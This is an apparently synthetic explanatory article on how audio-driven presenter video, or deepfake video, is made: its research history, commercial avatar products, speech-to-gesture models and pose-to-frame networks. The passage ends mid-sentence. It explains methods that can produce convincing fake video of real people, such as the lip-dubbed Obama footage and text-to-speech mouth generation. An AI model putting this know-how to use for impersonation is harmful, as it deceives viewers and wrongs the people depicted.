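# Synthetic presenter video generated from audio: how it is made, how real it looks and how it is misused

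## What audio-driven presenter video is and the ideas it rests on

Synthetic presenter video is generated video of a person who appears to speak to a camera or an audience. It is audio-driven when the software generates lip, face and body movements to match an existing speech recording. The presenter may be a real person, such as a lecturer who agreed to the process or a politician who doesn't know about it, or an invented one. Vendors usually call the figure on screen an avatar. Besides the recording, a system needs a source for the presenter's appearance. Older systems needed hours of footage of one person, while newer ones work from a single photograph, called the reference image.

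Press coverage tends to call audio-driven presenter video "deepfake", a word that also covers other techniques. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) defines a deepfake as "believable media generated by a deep neural network" and distinguishes techniques that ordinary usage lumps together. A face swap puts one person's face over real footage of another person, whose movements are kept, so somebody still has to perform on camera. Lip dubbing keeps the original face and regenerates only the mouth to match new words, leaving the eyes, hands and posture as they were filmed. Full presenter generation produces the entire frame, and the only human performance, if there is any, is the voice.

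Text-to-video generation starts from a typed description instead of a recording. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that a description specifies only part of a scene, and the generator fills in the rest. A recording constrains the video more tightly because it fixes the timing of every syllable and any viewer can check the mouth against the sound. Many systems accept both text and audio. *Human Motion Video Generation* (Xue, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than two hundred papers, counts any method that takes audio as audio-driven, on the grounds that sound shapes the result more than text does when both are present.

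### Why sound alone is a poor script

Speech carries far less information than the video generated from it. One early system reduced each thirtieth of a second of sound to 40 numbers and had to fill a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, which is small by current standards but still contains nearly 200,000 colour values. The missing detail has to come from what the network learned about people in general or about the particular person shown.

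Audio determines some of a speaker's movements more than others. *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) studied Barack Obama's weekly addresses and found that his speech correlated most strongly with the movement of his lips, cheeks and chin. It also correlated with some of his head motion, since his head stopped moving when he paused. The mouth often opens before a word starts, so the paper's network also needed the following 200 milliseconds of audio to predict the mouth shape at each moment.

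The link between audio and movement is much weaker further from the mouth. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *OmniHuman-1* that audio "has little correlation with body poses, background motion, camera movement, or lighting changes". A lecturer who says "there are two reasons" may hold up two fingers, open both palms or leave her hands on the desk, and all of these are right. Corona, Zanfir and colleagues (2024), in *VLOGGER*, call this a one-to-many mapping. It is a problem for any network that must give a single best answer, because averaging a raised hand and a lowered one puts the hand somewhere in between. *VLOGGER* therefore uses a model with built-in randomness, which picks one plausible movement instead of averaging them all.

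Viewers are least forgiving of errors around the mouth, the part of the picture that the audio determines best. When the University of Washington (2017) announced the Obama work, Supasorn Suwajanakorn explained that wrong teeth or a chin that moves at the wrong time immediately reveal that the video is fake. The mouth therefore leaves very little room for error. Hands are a different problem, because many gestures could fit the same recording and the audio gives almost no basis for choosing among them. Much of the engineering in this field goes into handling the mouth and hands separately, or finding enough data to handle them together.

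### The building blocks

Pose estimation software locates the parts of a body in an ordinary image. The simplest output is a set of points on joints and facial features, which a program can join into a stick figure. A tool called DensePose gives a fuller description by matching the visible pixels of a person to places on the surface of a standard body. Other tools fit a three-dimensional body model to the picture and output its shape and joint angles. Pose is useful because it splits the very hard problem of turning sound into video into two easier ones, turning sound into movement and movement into pictures. It also makes training data easy to produce, because running the estimator over footage of someone talking gives a pose to go with the sound for every frame, with no labelling by hand. However, the later stage receives only what the estimator detects. DensePose, for instance, does not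 explicitly represent blinks, lips or hair, and any estimator can make mistakes when one part of the body hides another.

A latent code is a short list of numbers that a network has learned to use in place of a much larger image. Engineers obtain such codes by training two networks together. The encoder compresses an image into a code and the decoder rebuilds the image from it, so the code must summarize what matters in the image. After training, the decoder can turn new codes into new images. The pair is usually a variational autoencoder, whose codes, Mirsky and Lee write, respond better to interpolation and modification. A point between two codes tends to decode into a sensible picture, which is useful for generating movement. Compression makes the images somewhat less sharp, and fine detail is lost first.

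An image-to-image network turns one kind of picture into another, such as a drawn pose into a photographic frame. The standard early design, pix2pix, learns from matched pairs. It generates a photograph from each drawing, then adjusts itself according to how the result compares with the real frame the drawing came from. Connections that bypass the network's compressed middle layers carry detail forward, which helps keep an elbow in the same place in the drawing and the photograph. Because pix2pix generates each frame separately, two nearly identical poses can yield slightly different collars or teeth, which causes flicker in playback. Researchers call the missing consistency between frames temporal coherence.

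The sharpness of these photographs often comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. In pix2pix, the discriminator also receives the drawing, so it can reject a realistic photograph that shows the wrong pose. After training, engineers keep only the generator. The two networks easily fall out of balance during training, and the generator may then produce the same few safe images over and over.

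Diffusion models are another way to generate realistic images and video. During training, the software adds known amounts of random noise to real images or videos, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate something new, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, each guided by text, audio or a reference image. Different starting noise gives a different result, which is useful because many gestures can fit the same sentence. Generation takes a lot of computation because each step runs a large network again. Many systems reduce the computation by working on latent codes, which are compressed representations of the video, and decoding them into frames only at the end.

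### From a borrowed mouth to a whole presenter

Attempts to put new words into old footage predate these networks. In 1997 a system called Video Rewrite searched existing film for mouth movements that matched a new soundtrack, with striking results on a few short clips. It had too little footage for general use. Suwajanakorn and colleagues note that it could find the right sequence of three speech sounds only 6% of the time. Most later work used laboratory footage of people reading prepared sentences under controlled light.

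The Obama project returned to using existing footage, in this case 17 hours of it, or nearly two million frames. A network turned audio into the outline of the lips, and the software built realistic skin and teeth to fit. A compositing step then blended this lower face into an existing clip and adjusted the clip's timing so that head movements and pauses in speech lined up. The eyes, torso and background all came from existing footage, so the result was lip dubbing of very high quality. The team also used only words that Obama had really spoken. Steve Seitz said that they had "very consciously decided against" putting other people's words into anyone's mouth. That limit was partly the researchers' choice, and the field soon moved past it. Within months, *ObamaNet* (Kumar, Sotelo and colleagues, 2018) described a chain of networks that turned any typed text into synthetic speech and generated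 Obama's mouth movements to match.

Also in 2018, *Everybody Dance Now* showed that poses could drive a photographic image of a whole body, but those poses came from another person's dancing, not from sound. In *LumièreNet*, Kim and Ganapathi (2019) combined the two approaches and generated video of an entire lecturer from her narration, after filming her for about four hours.

The next advance removed the need to film the person being animated. Corona and colleagues trained VLOGGER on videos of 800,000 different people, after which it could animate a stranger from one image. They describe it as the first approach to generate talking and moving humans from speech. That claim holds only for people outside the training data, since LumièreNet had generated such video of one instructor five years earlier. A year after VLOGGER, ByteDance's OmniHuman-1 extended the single-photograph method to full-body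 shots and to people handling objects. *AptAvatar* (2026) describes a shift from early systems that modelled motion and appearance separately to diffusion systems that model them together.

Until recently these generators were too slow for conversation. Many process a whole clip at once, so each frame depends on later ones, and they need many rounds of noise removal. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) uses such a generator to train a faster one that produces frames in order and in few steps. The new generator runs 33 times faster than the slow one on a single Nvidia H200 chip and keeps up with real time for videos lasting minutes. It also generates the voice together with the picture, so it is not strictly audio-driven. Live systems increasingly fall outside the older definition, which assumes a finished recording.

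### Lawful work

Kim and Ganapathi built LumièreNet to produce course videos. They worked at Udacity, an online-course company that has to refresh its lectures constantly, and every refresh required an instructor, a studio and a crew. Their own shoot took eight hours to produce four hours of usable material, even without the usual retakes. Recording a new narration is much quicker. They proposed the idea on the condition that the instructor consent throughout and that the video be labeled as synthetic.

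Translation is attractive for the same economic reasons. A company with one training film and staff in twenty countries can replace the soundtrack and regenerate the speaker's mouth, or the whole speaker, for each language. Synthesia (2026), which sells presenter video to businesses, advertises more than 160 languages. In 2017, Suwajanakorn and colleagues suggested other uses, including letting deaf people lip-read a face generated from telephone audio, and video calls that transmit only sound and rebuild the face at the other end.

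Companies have also begun using avatars for announcements. When Zoom reported quarterly results on May 21, 2025, its chief executive, Eric Yuan, delivered his part through an avatar made with the company's own product. In the published script (Zoom, 2025), the avatar is introduced as an avatar before it starts, and Yuan then repeats the point. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) note in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* that the avatar was a recording and could not answer the analysts' questions afterwards. A year earlier, Yuan had spoken of AI clones that would attend meetings in people's place, which are considerably harder to build.

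News reading suits the technique well because an anchor faces the camera, moves little and works from a script. *A Neural Lip-Sync Framework for Synthesizing Photorealistic Virtual News Anchors* (2020) describes a high-resolution system demonstrated on news anchoring, though it is a lip-sync method and does not generate the whole body. On November 24, 2026, HeyGen (2026), another avatar company, announced a social media channel built around an avatar of the entrepreneur Gary Vaynerchuk, who is its partner in the project. Synthesia proposes conversational agents that run training sessions and screen job candidates.

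### The products in late 2026

HeyGen's current model, Avatar 6, works from a photograph or footage, generates video at 2K resolution, and can show two avatars talking to each other in one frame. HeyGen concedes that earlier versions recycled the same gestures. Avatar 6 chooses gestures based on the script, and users can also write in emotions and movements. HeyGen advertises the result as "84.4% indistinguishable" from real footage. Raters saw a real and a generated clip of the same sentence side by side, and in 42.2% of 270 answers they mistook the generated one for the real one. The company doubles that figure because guessing would give 50%, so 84.4% is not the share of viewers who were deceived. In a round-up of its October releases, HeyGen (2026) also listed its own voice model and 30 new avatars for live use.

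Synthesia replaced its Express-2 model with Express-3 on every plan in July 2026. In *Meet Express-3, our most lifelike avatar yet*, Synthesia promises closer lip sync, more varied gestures and a performance that changes with the mood of the script. According to Synthesia's documentation for Express-2, that model had a separate component that generated co-speech gestures from audio alone. A commercial product was therefore still generating movement and picture separately after much of the research had moved to single networks. Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API* lets enterprise customers put a live talking avatar on their own websites. Customers can supply their own language model, speech recognition and voice, while Synthesia renders the face.

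HeyGen's published comparisons give an overview of the market, though HeyGen competes in it. They cover products including VEED, Argil, Creatify, Akool, Hedra, Colossyan, D-ID and a second version of OmniHuman. Barrington and colleagues also list Tavus and Anam as sellers of live conversational avatars. When the systems could start from footage of the person, the closest rival to HeyGen's Avatar 6 was, surprisingly, Kling 4.0, a general-purpose video generator. Raters preferred Avatar 6 to Kling in only 54.9% of comparisons, but to Synthesia's personal avatar in 93.6%. Two other general-purpose models, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0, also did better against Avatar 6 than any of the dedicated avatar products in that test.

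## From speech to body movement

LumièreNet, the lecture-video system that Kim and Ganapathi built at Udacity, uses three small, separate networks. The first turns narration into short codes, the second turns the codes into pictures of a body in motion, and the third turns those pictures into photographic frames. The first two networks produce all of the movement.

### One problem split into three

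Kim and Ganapathi call the recording x, the codes z, the pose images w and the finished frames y. The goal is P(y|x), the probability of a video given a recording, and they split it into three factors:

P(y|x) = P(y|w) P(w|z) P(z|x)

From right to left, these stand for codes given sound, pose images given codes, and frames given pose images. Each network in LumièreNet produces a single output and passes it on, so in practice the equation describes three functions applied one after another. A full calculation would instead sum the product over every possible sequence of codes and poses.

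The split depends on two assumptions. One is P(y|w,x) = P(y|w), which means that the recording affects a frame only through the pose image. This makes engineering easier because the image network doesn't need sound and can be trained or replaced separately. However, anything audible that the pose image doesn't capture cannot reach the viewer. The pose images come from DensePose, which largely ignores the lips, so even a clear vowel leaves only a faint trace in them. Kim and Ganapathi report that the lips still open and close almost perfectly in time with the narration, but that finer mouth movement fades in places and the eyes sometimes point in different directions. They partly blame DensePose and suggest adding explicit facial points.

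The other assumption is P(w|z,x) = P(w|z), which means that the recording affects the pose image only through the code. The audio network then has to predict only 128 numbers per frame instead of a whole image, which would need far more memory and contain much redundancy. The compression also discards some detail, which in LumièreNet was mainly in the fingers. The codes preserved body shape very well but blurred the lines between fingers, and the blur remained in the finished video, where it makes the frames recognizable as fake.

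### From four hours of footage to 128 numbers

Kim and Ganapathi used a single camera to film one instructor in front of plain grey paper while she read three- to four-minute scripts from a prompter. Four hours of footage at 30 frames per second comes to about 432,000 frames. They shrank each frame and cropped it to a central square of 256 by 256 pixels. The instructor faced the camera in the middle of the picture, which suits DensePose because one part of the body rarely hides another in that position.

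DensePose labels each visible point on her body with a body segment and two coordinates, much like longitude and latitude. LumièreNet stores these labels as an ordinary colour image, which shows a flat figure in false colours with no lighting, clothing or background.

The variational autoencoder then compresses each figure from 196,608 values to a code of 128, a ratio of 1,536 to 1. Kim and Ganapathi trained it by running the original and rebuilt images through an existing image-recognition network and comparing the features it extracted, rather than comparing the images pixel by pixel. Earlier work had found this method better at preserving spatial structure. Such heavy compression probably works only because the footage varies so little, showing one woman in one setting from one angle. The codes are therefore specific to her, and a second instructor would need new footage and new training.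 Kim and Ganapathi suggest building a shared set of codes from many instructors, so that a few videos of a new instructor would be enough.

### From sound to codes

The sound needs compressing too. Every 33.3 milliseconds, the length of one video frame, the software takes a 44-millisecond slice of the recording and measures its energy in 40 frequency bands, together called a mel filterbank. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing. Each frame has exactly one slice, so the sound doesn't have to be stretched to fit the video.

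A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, turns these measurements into codes. An LSTM works through a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. LumièreNet's is bidirectional: one pass runs forwards through the recording and another runs backwards, so each prediction draws on sound from before and after that moment. This helps when a mouth opens before a word begins, but it also means that the system needs a finished recording. Each input also has a look-back window of 15 frames, or half a second. Kim and Ganapathi tried several window lengths and found the window crucial for lowering the error and keeping the reconstructed body steady.

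For one second of narration, the amounts of data are:

| Stage | Values per frame | Values per second |
|---|---|---|
| Audio features | 40 | 1,200 |
| Codes | 128 | 3,840 |
| Pose images | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 | 5,898,240 |

Converting sound to codes roughly triples the amount of data, and converting the codes to pose images multiplies it by 1,536. Nearly all of the expansion therefore happens in the decoder, which was trained only on images. The audio network has the much smaller task of selecting a pose for each moment.

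### Why the hands barely move

The audio network handles hand movement poorly. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Speech2Video Synthesis with 3D Skeleton Regularization and Expressive Body Poses*, built a similar pipeline at Baidu and trained it on speeches found online. The generated body repeated the same few patterns, whereas the real speakers made emphatic gestures at particular moments. They also thought LumièreNet's lecturer moved little apart from her mouth. Kim and Ganapathi called their system's gestures smooth but also wanted more variety.

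The likely cause is that the LSTM was trained to minimise squared error. Suppose that on a certain phrase a lecturer raises her hand 40 centimetres half the time and leaves it on the desk the other half, with no difference in her voice. A network that always predicts 40, or always predicts 0, is off by 40 half the time, so its average squared error is 800. A network that always predicts 20 is off by 20 every time, but its average squared error is only 400. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 20, even though she never holds her hand at that height.

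The general rule takes one line of algebra. If Y is the true position and c the prediction, then

average of (Y − c)² given x = Var(Y|x) + (E[Y|x] − c)²

where E[Y|x] is the average position given the sound and Var(Y|x) is the spread around that average. The network controls only the second term, and it can bring that term to zero by predicting the average.

The same algebra gives the amount of movement lost. The total variance of a hand's position is the variance of these averages plus the average variance around them, and a perfectly trained network reproduces only the first part. If sound explained a fifth of the variance in hand position (an invented figure), the generated hand positions would have a fifth of the real variance, or about 45% of the real amplitude. The lips lose much less movement because sound explains most of it.

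Because LumièreNet averages codes, which blend more cleanly than pixels, it should produce a clean picture of a woman who hardly gestures rather than a double exposure of two hands. This is harder to recognise as a fault in a single frame. *Gesticulator* (2020), which describes another speech-to-gesture system, reports the same tendency, with less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in the generated motion than in the real motion. The paper attributes this to the model always producing the same motion for the same speech, which probably keeps it near the average pose.

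### Training against stillness

Ginosar, Bar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Individual Styles of Conversational Gesture*, used an adversarial loss to deal with averaging. They collected 144 hours of video of ten people: five talk-show hosts, three lecturers and two televangelists. OpenPose software marked 49 points on the neck, shoulders, arms and hands 15 times a second. They trained a separate network for each speaker, which takes about four seconds of sound and outputs all 64 poses at once.

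Their basic loss was absolute error, which pushes predictions towards the median rather than the mean, as squared error does. People's hands are at rest for most of the time they speak, so a network that predicts poses close to the median still produces too little movement.

The adversarial part adds a discriminator, as in a GAN, but for motion instead of images. It receives the differences between successive poses, which are in effect the speed and direction of every joint. A hand that hovers in an average position produces differences close to zero, unlike those of a lively speaker, so the discriminator learns to reject them. The generator is trained to produce motion that the discriminator accepts while keeping its absolute error low, and a fixed weight balances the two goals.

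The discriminator made the error score worse. Across the ten speakers, the average error was 0.67 without it and 0.73 with it, the same as for a motionless figure in each speaker's median pose. Ginosar and colleagues had expected this. A network that produces one definite gesture will often produce a different one from the speaker's, which raises the error more than a compromise between possible gestures would. Low error is therefore a poor guide to good gesturing, and LumièreNet was trained toward the wrong target for the hands.

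People's judgments were more favourable, at least for a lively speaker. Ginosar and colleagues showed 300 participants pairs of moving stick figures, one real and one generated, and asked which matched the speech. If participants could not tell the two apart, they would choose the generated figure 50% of the time. For 12-second clips of John Oliver, they chose it 27.8% of the time with the discriminator and 19.8% without it. For Seth Meyers, who sits fairly still, the extra movement the discriminator produced lowered the share from 33.1% to 22.0%.

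In the same test, real gestures of Oliver's, taken at random from other videos, fooled participants 29.1% of the time, a rate not significantly different from the trained network's. Participants reacted to whether the motion was realistic and hardly at all to whether it fitted the words, though Ginosar and colleagues did not check that they listened to the sound. The sound does contain some information about gesture. When the network started from the speaker's actual pose, its error was 0.49 without audio and 0.47 with it. This small gain came mostly from a few speakers who make large movements.

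### Bones that keep their length

Liao and colleagues handled the missing gestures more manually, but they first needed footage in which software could locate the fingers. Online video was unsuitable because a typical camera exposure of up to 33 milliseconds blurs moving hands. They instead filmed two people, an English-speaking woman and a Chinese-speaking man, for three hours each in their own studio, with the exposure fixed at 5 milliseconds.

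At first their LSTM predicted OpenPose points as 2D positions in the image. The arms and fingers of the resulting figures grew and shrank. A list of points doesn't fix the distance between the wrist and the elbow, so a small independent error in each point changes the length of the bone between them. Blending two poses makes the problem worse. If a straight arm hangs down in one pose and points sideways in the other, the point halfway between the two hand positions is only about 71% of an arm's length from the shoulder, so the arm shortens by nearly a third in mid-gesture and then grows back.

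The remedy was SMPL-X, a three-dimensional model of the human body that describes a pose by joint angles. Halfway between 0 and 90 degrees is 45 degrees, and the arm keeps its length throughout. The model has 119 parameters:

- 75 for the body's overall orientation and the joints outside the hands
- 24 for the hands
- 10 for body shape, which sets the length of the bones
- 10 for facial expression

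To fit the model to a frame, the software adjusts the parameters until the model's joints, projected onto the image, fall as close as possible to the OpenPose points. Points that OpenPose detects with low confidence count for less. Each video shows one person standing still, so Liao and colleagues estimated body shape (10 parameters) and overall orientation (3 parameters) from the first frame and kept them fixed. That leaves 106 parameters for the LSTM to predict. Fixed bone lengths prevent stretching but don't by themselves stop an elbow from bending the wrong way, though joint limits are much easier to impose on angles than on loose points.

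The LSTM runs in one direction, and its output lags the audio by 200 milliseconds so that it can use a little of the sound that follows each pose. Because the parameters differ in scale, training weights errors in the mouth and face 100 times as heavily as errors in the body, and errors in the hands four times as heavily. The training loss is again squared error, and the motion was still repetitive.

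### A dictionary of gestures

Liao and colleagues therefore added the missing gestures by hand. At the end of filming, they asked each person to strike poses for certain words, such as "huge", "tiny", "up", "down", "me" and "you". They selected the best poses and built a dictionary that links each word to a pose or short movement described by the 106 parameters.

Speech recognition finds the time of each word in a new recording. If the voice is synthetic, the speech generator supplies the times instead. The software looks up each word and decides at random whether to insert its pose, because people don't point at themselves every time they say "I". The probability can differ from word to word. An inserted pose overwrites the LSTM's output at that moment. The body takes 0.6 seconds to move into the pose, holds it for 0.3 seconds, and takes another 0.6 seconds to return. During both movements,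 each parameter changes at a constant rate, which works only because the parameters are angles.

Liao and colleagues showed people pairs of generated videos, one with inserted poses and one without, and asked which was more expressive. The versions with inserted poses received 80.6% of the votes. This strongly supports the narrow claim that people notice the gestures and read them as expression. The researchers did not ask whether the gestures looked natural or suited the sentence. Viewers might well find a presenter who spreads her arms at every "huge" more expressive but also tiresome after a while.

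The dictionary is also a partial return to an older method. The first gesture systems, in the 1990s, used hand-written rules to turn speech into predefined gestures. *Motion-example-controlled Co-speech Gesture Generation Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) notes that writing the rules and cutting up the motion took a lot of work. Speech2Video uses a network for ordinary movement and rules only for the words in its dictionary.

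### How much speech the mouth needs

Liao and colleagues measured accuracy at the mouth because speech largely determines how the mouth moves, while many different gestures can fit the same words. They recorded new sentences, generated the motion, projected the generated mouth onto the image and calculated its average distance in pixels from the real mouth. They varied the amount of training footage and the voice, lowering the pitch of the woman's recording in steps to simulate three men. They also trained a version on text.

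| Input | 30 minutes of training | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original voice | 1.769 | 1.730 | 1.733 |
| Simulated young man | 1.838 | 1.868 | 1.809 |
| Simulated middle-aged man | 1.911 | 1.983 | 1.930 |
| Simulated old man | 1.992 | 2.012 | 2.047 |
| Text | 2.043 | 2.024 | 1.993 |

Extra footage hardly helps when the input is sound. Liao and colleagues conclude that half an hour covers the range of English pronunciation. Results from text keep improving with more footage, which they attribute to spelling being more varied than sound, because "pair" and "pear" are different inputs for the same mouth movement. The voice has the clearest effect. With two hours of training, the error is 18% higher for the simulated old man than for the original speaker. This is a weakness in a system meant to take any narration, although all the differences amount to about a third of a pixel and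 a recording with lowered pitch is only a rough stand-in for another person.

The LSTM was also sensitive to perfect silence, which had never occurred in training and distorted the mouth during pauses. Studio recordings contain faint background noise when nobody is speaking, but synthetic speech contains none. Liao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding white noise to the synthetic speech.

*Text2Video* (2021), a follow-up, drops the learned link from sound to movement. It stores a short sequence of mouth poses for each phoneme, or basic speech sound, and blends the sequences in the order of the text. English has about 40 phonemes, and a recording of 44 words or 20 sentences covers them all, so the method needs less than a minute of video. The speaker's voice no longer matters because the software doesn't use it to choose the mouth shapes. The method produces only a talking head, and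 it would be hard to extend to the arms because phonemes don't correspond to fixed gestures.

### From one best guess to many possible gestures

By 2025 researchers had mostly stopped asking a network for one best gesture. Current systems generate the sequence of poses with a diffusion model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing High-Fidelity Co-Speech Gesture Video Generation*, give the training loss as

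L = E‖x₀ − G(xₜ, t, A)‖²

Here x₀ is the real sequence of poses, xₜ is the same sequence with noise added, t is the amount of noise and A is the sound. The network G receives the noisy version and has to recover the clean one.

The training again uses squared error, but the hands don't freeze because the network also receives xₜ. At the first step, when xₜ is pure noise, the network's best answer is the average, with the lecturer's hand at 20 centimetres. The software moves only part of the way towards that answer, and the random starting point leaves the hand slightly nearer to one gesture than to the other. At the next step, the network receives this slight difference as input, and the average over the gestures that fit it shifts to, say, 25 centimetres. The difference grows with each step until only one gesture fits, and the hand ends up either raised or on the desk. A different random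 start can give the other result from the same recording.

Yang and colleagues also control how closely the motion follows the sound. During training, they withhold the audio 10% of the time so that the network learns to produce plausible motion with and without it. When generating, they take the difference between the network's outputs with and without audio and multiply it by an adjustable factor. With a larger factor, the motion follows the speech more closely but varies less.

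Yang and colleagues also use flat image points for their skeletons, 133 of them for the face, hands and body, despite Baidu's trouble with stretched arms. To help keep the proportions right, they give the network the skeleton from the presenter's photograph along with the noisy sequence, and they trained it on 405 hours of video with nearly 18,000 speakers. Without the photograph's skeleton, a measure of how well the finished video preserves the person's identity fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Attaching each slice of sound directly to the pose for the same frame mattered even more for the lips. When the network instead had to learn which sounds belonged to which poses, through a common technique called cross-attention, a standard lip-sync score fell from 6.28 to 0.77.

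*MMGT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes more account of the difference between face and hands. Its diffusion model describes each frame with 402 numbers and generates a sequence in 50 steps. Separate branches for the face and body, each with its own connection to the sound, merge at the end. The loss compares position, speed and acceleration with the real motion, and it gives the face three times the weight of the body. On four speakers, a measure of the distance between generated and real gestures was 6.02, against 6.72 for the best alternative. The gestures were slightly less varied than those of the other models, though Wang and colleagues argue that jitter can distort the measure of variety. The other models also used diffusion, so the comparison doesn't show how much diffusion gains over an LSTM. MMGT still fails when a hand touches the face or handles an object, probably because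 such moments are rare in the training data and nothing in the model represents contact.

Much of LumièreNet's design has survived the change. MMGT still generates poses before frames. *Seamless Interaction* (2025) predicts separate codes for body and face, draws the body as a moving skeleton, and passes that to a video generator. *GestureFAR* (2026) compresses motion into codes of 128 numbers, the same size as LumièreNet's, but each code covers four frames, so it needs 960 numbers per second instead of 3,840. It also works without future sound, as it must in live conversation. This makes gestures considerably harder to generate, because people often start to move before they say the word.

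Newer models seem to time their movements better. *SmoothSync* (2026) describes a diffusion model whose figures move their hands up and down on stressed words and stay still when the speaker pauses, whereas earlier models kept moving. It is much less certain that the gestures suit what the speaker is saying. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, reviewed 26 recent papers on animated 3D characters and found that none had assessed this separately from the quality of the motion. People tend to rate smooth, attractive movement as a good match for the speech even when the model never used the speech.

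Nagy and colleagues avoided the problem when they tested six recent models. Viewers saw motion from one model twice, once with the speech it was generated for and once with unrelated speech, and chose the better match. In a separate test without sound, they judged how realistic the motion looked. Older models did as well as newer ones on realism. The motion did not match the speech as closely as earlier papers had reported, even for models designed specifically to achieve this.

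## From poses to photographic video

The last stage of these systems starts from a series of drawings: coloured stick figures in Baidu's Speech2Video, and flat bodies in false colours in LumièreNet. An image-to-image network has to turn each drawing into a photographic frame of one particular person, with her skin, hair, clothes and background. The frames also have to be consistent with one another when they play at 30 a second.

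### Learning from matched pairs

Each training pair consists of a real frame, y, and the drawing, w, that pose estimation software made from it. In *Everybody Dance Now*, Chan, Ginosar and colleagues (2018) used such pairs to generate video of untrained people dancing like professionals. No footage shows a student and a ballerina in exactly the same poses, so they trained the network only on the student's own frames and drawings. They then gave it drawings of the ballerina, adjusted for her height and distance from the camera. A presenter system works the same way, except that its drawings come from speech.

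Pix2pix is a GAN. Its generator G turns the drawing into a picture, G(w). The discriminator D receives a drawing together with a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is a real frame. Training adjusts G to lower the following quantity and D to raise it:

E[log D(w, y)] + E[log(1 − D(w, G(w)))] + λ E|y − G(w)|

This is the pix2pix objective, where E means the average over the training pairs. If D gives 0.9 to real frames and 0.1 to generated ones, the first two terms add up to about −0.21. If G improves until D can do no better than give every picture 0.5, their sum falls to about −1.39, the lowest value possible against a fully trained discriminator.

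The last term measures the difference between the generated and real pixels, and its weight, λ, was 100 in the original design. Alone, this term would produce blurred pictures because it favours intermediate values, just as the squared error produces half-raised hands in LumièreNet. Real frames are sharp, so the discriminator learns to reject blur, while the pixel term keeps colours and positions close to the original. The standard discriminator scores small overlapping patches, typically 70 by 70 pixels, which focuses its training on texture.

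### Why separate frames flicker

Applied to video, pix2pix assumes that

P(y|w) = P(y₁|w₁) × P(y₂|w₂) × P(y₃|w₃) × …

Each factor contains only one drawing and one frame, so the network generates any detail missing from the drawing, such as a crease in a sleeve, anew 30 times a second.

Small errors in the drawing make this worse. *Single-frame Regularization for Temporally Stable CNNs* (Eilertsen, Mantiuk and Unger, 2019) describes image networks of this kind as "notoriously sensitive to small changes in the input". Researchers often measure flicker by shifting the previous frame's pixels to where the movement should have carried them and subtracting the result from the new frame. Eilertsen and colleagues found a remedy that takes little computation and needs no video. During training, they shifted, rotated or zoomed a still image very slightly and penalised the network unless its output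 changed in the same way. This made video much smoother in their two tests, colouring black-and-white faces and recovering overexposed detail, but they did not try it on poses.

A flat drawing is ambiguous about depth. A forearm that looks short may point towards the camera or away from it, and the network can render it differently in successive frames. To reduce this ambiguity, *Dance Dance Generation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave its network the two previous poses along with the current one. When viewers were asked to pick the steadiest of four generated videos, the full system got 29.7% of the votes and a frame-by-frame network got 19.4%, where an equal share would be 25%. The full system also differed in other ways, so the older poses may not explain the whole improvement.

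### Generating frames in pairs

Everybody Dance Now makes each frame depend on the one before. The generator paints the first frame of a pair from its drawing and a blank image, and the second from its drawing and the first generated frame. The discriminator receives both drawings and both frames, so it can reject two good photographs that don't belong next to each other. The adversarial part of the objective becomes

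E[log D(wₜ, wₜ₊₁, yₜ, yₜ₊₁)] + E[log(1 − D(wₜ, wₜ₊₁, G(wₜ), G(wₜ₊₁)))]

A separate face network then outputs a correction for a square of 128 by 128 pixels around the nose, and the software adds this correction to the pixels already there. The face network has its own discriminator, and Chan and colleagues trained it after finishing the main network.

They tested both additions on videos of five people. Viewers found the full system more realistic than frame-by-frame generation in 58.8% of comparisons, and more realistic than the version without the face network in 53.9%. These gains are modest, since 50% would mean no preference. In the video of a man in a loose shirt, generating frames in pairs reduced flicker but added false texture to the shirt, and viewers were evenly split between the two versions.

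### Copying what has not changed

Most of what appears in a frame of video was already in the previous one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Video-to-Video Synthesis*, built a more elaborate system, vid2vid, around this fact. It generates each frame from the current drawing, the two previous drawings and the two previous generated frames. One part of the system estimates optical flow, which is how far and in what direction each pixel moves between frames. Another paints a new picture, h. A third produces a mask, m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the software combines the results:

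new frame = (1 − m) × previous frame moved along the flow + m × h

In a lecture video, m would be close to 0 on the wall and the jacket, which the software can copy. It would be close to 1 where the lips part and show teeth that were hidden a moment before. Values in between help when the presenter leans towards the camera, because copied pixels would spread out and blur unless the network blended in new detail.

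vid2vid also has two kinds of discriminator. One scores single frames against their drawings. The other scores runs of successive frames against the optical flow, at several frame rates, so that it can pick up slow changes as well as fast ones.

Wang and colleagues measured the benefit on street scenes. A frame-by-frame network made each picture look photographic, but the lane markings and buildings changed from one frame to the next. Viewers preferred vid2vid in 87% of comparisons on German streets and 61% on Beijing streets. They also preferred the full system to a version without the copying step in 67% of comparisons and to one without the video discriminator in 84%. Scoring several frames together therefore seems to have mattered more than copying pixels.

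It is less clear that these techniques help with people. Chan and colleagues trained both systems on dancers at 512 by 256 pixels and found the results comparable, even though they had left out their own face network. They could not compare the systems at higher resolution because vid2vid needed too much memory. Building on earlier output also risks drift, the gradual loss of identity or picture quality. Wang and colleagues saw cars slowly change colour during a video.

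### LumièreNet's three extra terms

LumièreNet's image network, SeqPix2Pix, keeps the pix2pix generator and changes how it learns. Kim and Ganapathi added a second network, the predictor P, which receives two successive frames and outputs a guess at the next one. If A stands for the adversarial loss, the whole objective is

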